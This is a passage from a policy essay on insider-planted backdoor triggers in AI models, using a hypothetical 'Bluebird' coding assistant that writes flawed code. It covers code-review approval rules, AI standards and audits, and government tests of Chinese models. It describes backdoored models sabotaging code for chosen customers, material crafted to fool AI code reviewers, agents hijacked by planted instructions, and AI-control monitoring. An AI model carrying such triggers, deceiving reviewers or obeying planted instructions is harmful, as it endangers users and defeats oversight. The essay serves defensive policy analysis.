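AI agents make approvals harder to count. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. Claude now writes most of the company's code. If the same model writes and reviews a change, the two steps may share every blind spot, and $c$ in the formula above could be nearly as large as $p$. Thiergart and colleagues also warn about material designed to fool AI code reviewers. An insider could test such material against the reviewing model many times before submitting anything, which would be risky to try with a human colleague.

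A person might also get around the rule by telling an agent to write a change and then approving it themselves. The log would show two names, but only one human would have made the decision. Companies can prevent this by treating the person who instructed the agent as the author and requiring approval from somebody else. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that government employees use AI systems from different developers to check each other's work. A developer could do the same in its reviews to make shared failures less common, though models trained on much the same internet text may still miss the same things.

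A second reviewer is useful only if the author can't control it, just as the second part of Russell and colleagues' split random number generator is useful only if the first part can't control it. An AI reviewer doesn't meet that condition if the author can configure it or edit its instructions.

### What the rules cost

Approvals take time, and training teams change their data and code constantly. If a company made 1,000 changes a week and each review took half an hour, it would need the equivalent of 12 or 13 full-time reviewers. They would have to understand the changes, so most would otherwise be doing research. Overworked reviewers are also more likely to approve changes without reading them.

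Banerjee and Aarne suggest having separate teams build different data filters, so that no insider understands the whole system. They acknowledge that this could make the filters worse and that it concentrates power in the few people who see everything.

The usual reply is to require more approval for riskier changes. Promoting a checkpoint or releasing a model happens rarely enough for several people to spend a day on it, while fixing a typo in a test file doesn't need two senior engineers. Anthropic reported that its extra code reviews hadn't significantly slowed its engineers, partly because Claude handled some of the routine work. The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to decide which changes are routine. An insider would try to make a dangerous change look routine, so whoever wrote the change shouldn't classify it.

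Another objection is that waiting for a second person's approval can delay an emergency response. NIST warns that requiring two people can be dangerous when somebody must respond immediately to protect the public. For example, if a deployed model starts helping attackers in the middle of the night, an engineer may need to act before a second engineer is awake to approve.

A company can reduce this problem by approving the emergency action in advance. At the August ceremony, IANA was partway through replacing the root key itself, and it signed separate sets of keys for going ahead, waiting and going back. Operators could go back without holding another ceremony. An AI developer could similarly let one person shut a model down or restore an earlier approved version, but require two people to install anything new.

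## Do today's AI standards and outside audits look for planted triggers?

Some standards tell developers to check their training data for tampering, but none of the main ones requires an outsider to search a finished model for a planted trigger. Outside auditors will soon start work at six large AI companies under an accord with the White House, but the published commitments don't mention such a search either.

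### What the written standards require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to addressing planted triggers. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. Developers who sign that chapter must state which attackers their security is meant to withstand, including insiders. They also agree to run background checks on people who could access unreleased weights and to check training data for signs of tampering.

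Signatories describe their measures to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. But the Code doesn't specify how good the data check must be, so a developer could presumably satisfy it with a filter as weak as the one in the Phantom Transfer experiment. Signatories often have to bring in outside evaluators as well. Those evaluations focus on weapons such as chemical and biological ones, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. An evaluator could spend months testing for these dangers without ever entering a trigger such as "Bluebird".

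The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their makers must, where appropriate, guard against poisoned data and tampered pre-trained models. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting technical standards for these rules. For most high-risk uses, the maker assesses its own product. A firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's backdoored model would therefore be looking for a trigger that the model's developer had missed, probably with less access to the model and fewer experts.

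ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. It includes a process for recording where data came from, which would help an investigator trace poisoned examples. An auditor paid by the company checks that it has the required processes and follows them, but doesn't certify the model itself. A company could therefore pass the audit while selling a model with a planted trigger, such as the Bluebird assistant.

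NIST's 2024 guide to secure development of generative AI, SP 800-218A, advises developers to analyse data for poisoning and tampering before training on it, and to protect weights from unauthorised changes. The advice is sensible but voluntary. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity has no equivalent of RAND's graded security levels for preventing theft. The NIST guide doesn't provide such levels, so a developer can't tell from it how much checking would stop a lone engineer and how much would stop a foreign intelligence service.

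| Instrument | Tampering by insiders | Evidence | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Covered, including training data | Reports on risks and security | The AI Office |
| EU standards for high-risk systems | Poisoning by anyone | Technical documentation | Usually the maker |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Left to the company's own risk assessment | Policies and records | An auditor the company pays |
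| NIST SP 800-218A | Tampering by anyone | None required | Nobody, unless a customer asks |
| White House accord | Not in the dated commitments | Not specified | An auditor the company hires |

### The White House accord

The accord dates from September 2026 and originally set no deadlines. In early December, the six companies that had signed it agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has promised:

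- By 31 December 2026, it will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The phrase "minimum internal standards" suggests that each company will write its own. If so, each company chooses the standards it is audited against, and an auditor hired in December may have to wait until the end of January to see them.

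The dated commitments also don't specify what the auditors may see, which matters more for finding a narrow trigger than anything else in the accord. In Anthropic's auditing game, the only team that failed was the one without the weights and training data. An accord auditor given only a login and policy documents would have little chance of finding the Bluebird backdoor. With the weights, training data and approval logs, the auditor might find it, or at least discover that the engineer gave a false account of where the examples came from.

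The board committee could be useful if an executive is suspected of planting a trigger, because directors, unlike engineers, can dismiss a chief executive. But directors can act only on what they know, and an auditor who reports to management would inform the suspect before the board.

The task force could also learn about triggers that companies discover themselves. In October it told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The article is about models that misbehave on their own, and a company might not consider a suspicious bias in its coding assistant to be that kind of incident. A rule that named suspected tampering would make clear that companies have to report it.

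### What the government has tested

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the US government's main point of contact with AI companies for testing. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned it to assess security risks in foreign models, including possible backdoors.

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek that September. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had placed where they would read them. The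 DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

None of these key findings is about a planted trigger. Hijacking, which NIST calls a key area of focus for CAISI, differs from a planted trigger because it exploits a model's general tendency to obey text it reads, and it can work even if nobody has tampered with the model. A model could resist every hijacking attempt and still contain the Bluebird backdoor, since that backdoor's trigger is the name of a project, not an instruction.

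Later evaluations focused on capability. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, reasoning, programming and cybersecurity. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which assessed how well another Chinese model could attack computers. Governments have good reason to want this information, but a bank can't use it to determine whether either model will write sound code for it.

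One CAISI test comes close to the right design for detecting planted triggers. The testers asked a model called Kimi K2 Thinking the same questions in different languages. NIST reports that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. Testers could check for one kind of trigger in a similar way, by keeping a programming task the same and changing the customer.

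*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes experiments in which the private security company Hirundo tested whether Qwen3-Coder, a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote less secure code for some customers than for others. An app for "a US defense contractor" was 19% more likely to be hackable than one for a Chinese defence contractor. When the customer was a Hong Kong democracy group, the model was 28% more likely to write an app that exposed its users' secrets to one another. Even when the prompt asked for secure code, the American contractor got hackable apps 27% more often than a neutral customer did.

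Hirundo then altered the model to remove its alignment with the Communist Party, and all three gaps disappeared. On ten other tasks, the altered model built working apps as often as the original. Hirundo sells this sort of service, so it had an interest in finding both a problem and a fix. If the results hold up, they support CrowdStrike's innocent explanation for DeepSeek-R1's insecure code, that it is a side effect of political training. They don't rule out sabotage, because an insider could have put the political bias and the insecure code into the same data.

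Such a test is affordable if the tester knows what to vary. Let $p$ be the average share of hackable programs and $\delta$ the gap between two customers. For an 80% chance of noticing the gap, at the usual 5% threshold for ruling out luck, the tester needs about

$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

programs for each customer. Suppose that 40% of the Chinese customer's programs are hackable. A rate 19% higher is 47.6%, and $n$ comes to about 680. Testing 200 possible customers would take 136,000 programs and produce around ten false alarms, which the tester could check by repeating those cases. CAISI could do this for obvious targets like government departments and defence companies. It would still miss a project name that nobody thought to include.

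CAISI could go further with open models, because it has their weights. It ran DeepSeek V4 itself on cloud machines, so it could have tried a scanner like Microsoft's. The result would have been hard to interpret, because Microsoft's researchers validated their scanner only on models with up to 14 billion weights. But no one can know whether such tools work on large models until someone tries them.

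### Judging a model by where it comes from

In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. One of its findings is that these models can behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", a description that would fit a backdoor.

The committees don't appear to have looked for planted triggers themselves. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists the methods of the seven-month investigation: document requests to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, classified briefings, closed-door discussions, and a review of others' research. The list includes no tests by the committees. The press release *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) gives the investigation's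 focus as the models' origin, data and training, how companies acquire them, and possible unauthorised copying of American models.

So the chairmen inferred much of the risk from the models' origin. They argue that a company that adopts a model also takes on the priorities and choices of its developers, who increasingly "answer to Beijing". The report drew on a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which accuses Chinese developers of training on billions of tokens taken from American models. If true, that is a good reason to distrust the companies' business conduct, but it isn't evidence that anyone hid a trigger in a model.

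A model's origin still matters. A government can put pressure on developers in its own country, and somebody choosing software for a power station can pick another supplier without proof of sabotage. The chairmen also point out that waiting can be expensive. Years after the first official warning, Congress had to provide $5 billion to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from American telephone networks. Much the same reasoning should have led NIST to replace $Q$, although a model costs far more to replace than a constant.

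The report's 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, systematic evaluation of those models, and an "AI bill of materials", according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). A bill of materials lists a product's components. This list would help because companies can rename and adapt a downloaded model until customers no longer know what they are using. If somebody found a trigger in Qwen, the list would show which products contained Qwen.

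A ban based on nationality, however, does nothing about an insider at an American company. It might even make such an insider more valuable to a foreign agency, which could no longer reach American targets through its own country's models. Checks on every supplier would cover both foreign models and insiders at American companies.

### The old weaknesses in new arrangements

VCAT's main advice after Dual EC was that NIST could consult the NSA but had to be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. By that standard, CAISI is in a much better position than NIST's cryptographers were in 2004. DeepSeek's own figures showed V4 level with American models that were about two months old. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* used tests that DeepSeek hadn't chosen, some of them unpublished, and concluded that V4 was about eight months behind. CAISI committed to its benchmarks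 beforehand, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

The accord gives auditors no comparable independence. The companies know far more about their models than any auditor does, and under the accord they choose the auditor and apparently write the standards. An auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason not to press the company too hard. Financial auditors work under a similar arrangement, but they can cite public accounting rules, and regulators can punish them.

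Some standards are written and published more openly than others. The EU appointed independent experts to write its Code, published their names and released three drafts for comment. An outsider could see who had proposed the contents of the drafts, or at least whom to ask. ISO's standards come from committees of national delegates, and most readers have to pay for the finished text, much as they did with ANSI's. CEN and CENELEC work in a similar way, although the EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to standards that form part of EU law. The companies' internal standards under the accord may never become public.

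The NSA no longer hides its role in writing this kind of guidance. Its name is on the front of the September advisory, so readers can take its interests into account. But outsiders can't judge any evidence in the House report's classified annex.

Stan reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the accord's task force. He oversees the US intelligence agencies, including the NSA. It makes sense to involve these agencies because they know more than anyone else about foreign spies and how they recruit insiders. But they would also benefit from a model that secretly helped them. Nothing suggests that the task force has sought hidden access to anyone's model. Still, foreign customers will notice that the official who oversees a codebreaking agency also leads a body that sets deadlines for safety audits.

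In the 2014 review, the seven visiting experts each wrote a separate report because US law on advisory committees didn't let them agree on a joint one. NIST said it planned to publish the reports. This arrangement was accidental, but it would be worth copying because it let readers see that Preneel was harsher than Cerf. AI companies will probably receive one report from one auditor, and none of the dated commitments requires them to publish it.

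Most of the new arrangements also test whether a company follows a procedure, and a bad design can pass such a test. Products using Dual EC passed validation because they implemented it correctly. A developer that screens its data, records its approvals and signs its weights can satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 and much of NIST's guidance even if its screening tool misses every poisoned example. Someone would have to try to get poisoned examples past the tool to discover that failure.

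### Four proposals

Banerjee and Aarne propose government-led exercises in which teams from the intelligence agencies would test the security of AI companies' systems, while private security firms would try to poison frontier models. Such "red teams" act as attackers so that defenders can find their weak points before a real attacker does.

This seems the most valuable of their four proposals, because it would produce miss rates. If a red team planted ten triggers and the auditors found only four, a clean audit would clearly be unreliable. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt, because an audit that misses about a quarter of triggers could still catch all ten. If it catches each trigger independently with probability $d$, it catches all ten with probability $d^{10}$, which is about 5% for $d = 74\%$. The miss rate for a real insider's triggers could be higher, since an insider who knew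 what the red team had tried would try something else.

Their second proposal is that NIST write voluntary frameworks for protecting a model throughout its development. Developers could ignore these. The government could give them a reason to comply by buying only from companies that follow the frameworks, but vendors who want a contract tend to do only what the test covers, as the rule on Dual EC's printed points showed. A framework that described attacks to withstand would probably stay useful longer than one that listed documents to produce.

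The third is a centre under the Department of Homeland Security where AI developers and security agencies would share information about threats. If an engineer left one company under suspicion and applied to another, or if the same poisoned dataset turned up at both, the companies could share what they knew. They would have to trust one another with embarrassing facts, and members might want to keep the centre's warnings from the public.

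Finally, they want new research programmes at the government's advanced research agencies, such as DARPA. Three programme managers would work on detecting tampering, securing AI infrastructure, and "AI control", which means assuming that a model may be compromised and using software to monitor it and block harmful actions as they happen. For example, a model from another developer might check every login routine the Bluebird assistant writes. This would work without anyone finding the trigger, but only if the checking model recognised the flaw in the code.

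Cost is the easiest objection to answer. Banerjee and Aarne limit their proposals to the most advanced models, so small developers would be exempt. They also report that the potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. One per cent of the later figure is $43 million, about seven times the extra money NIST put into cryptography and related work after Dual EC. Auditors' salaries are a harder problem, because people who can audit a frontier model can also earn a great deal by building one.

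Deciding how much to keep secret is more difficult. Developers don't want outsiders reading their training data, and publishing which triggers got past the auditors would help the next attacker. But if only the company and the government see the results, customers have to trust both. A reasonable compromise would be to publish how many planted triggers the auditors found and what access they had, and to keep the methods private for a while.

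The most serious objection is that governments may want hidden access themselves. A red team from an intelligence agency would learn which companies' defences fail and how, and the agency could keep those weaknesses for its own use instead of telling the companies. The US government already has a process for deciding whether to disclose flaws it finds in ordinary software, and it doesn't always disclose them. It would be safer to require that the company receive every finding from these exercises at the same time as the agency, and to have a body with no codebreaking duties run them. CAISI is a natural candidate, provided it has enough experts of its own to notice if a finding is missing.
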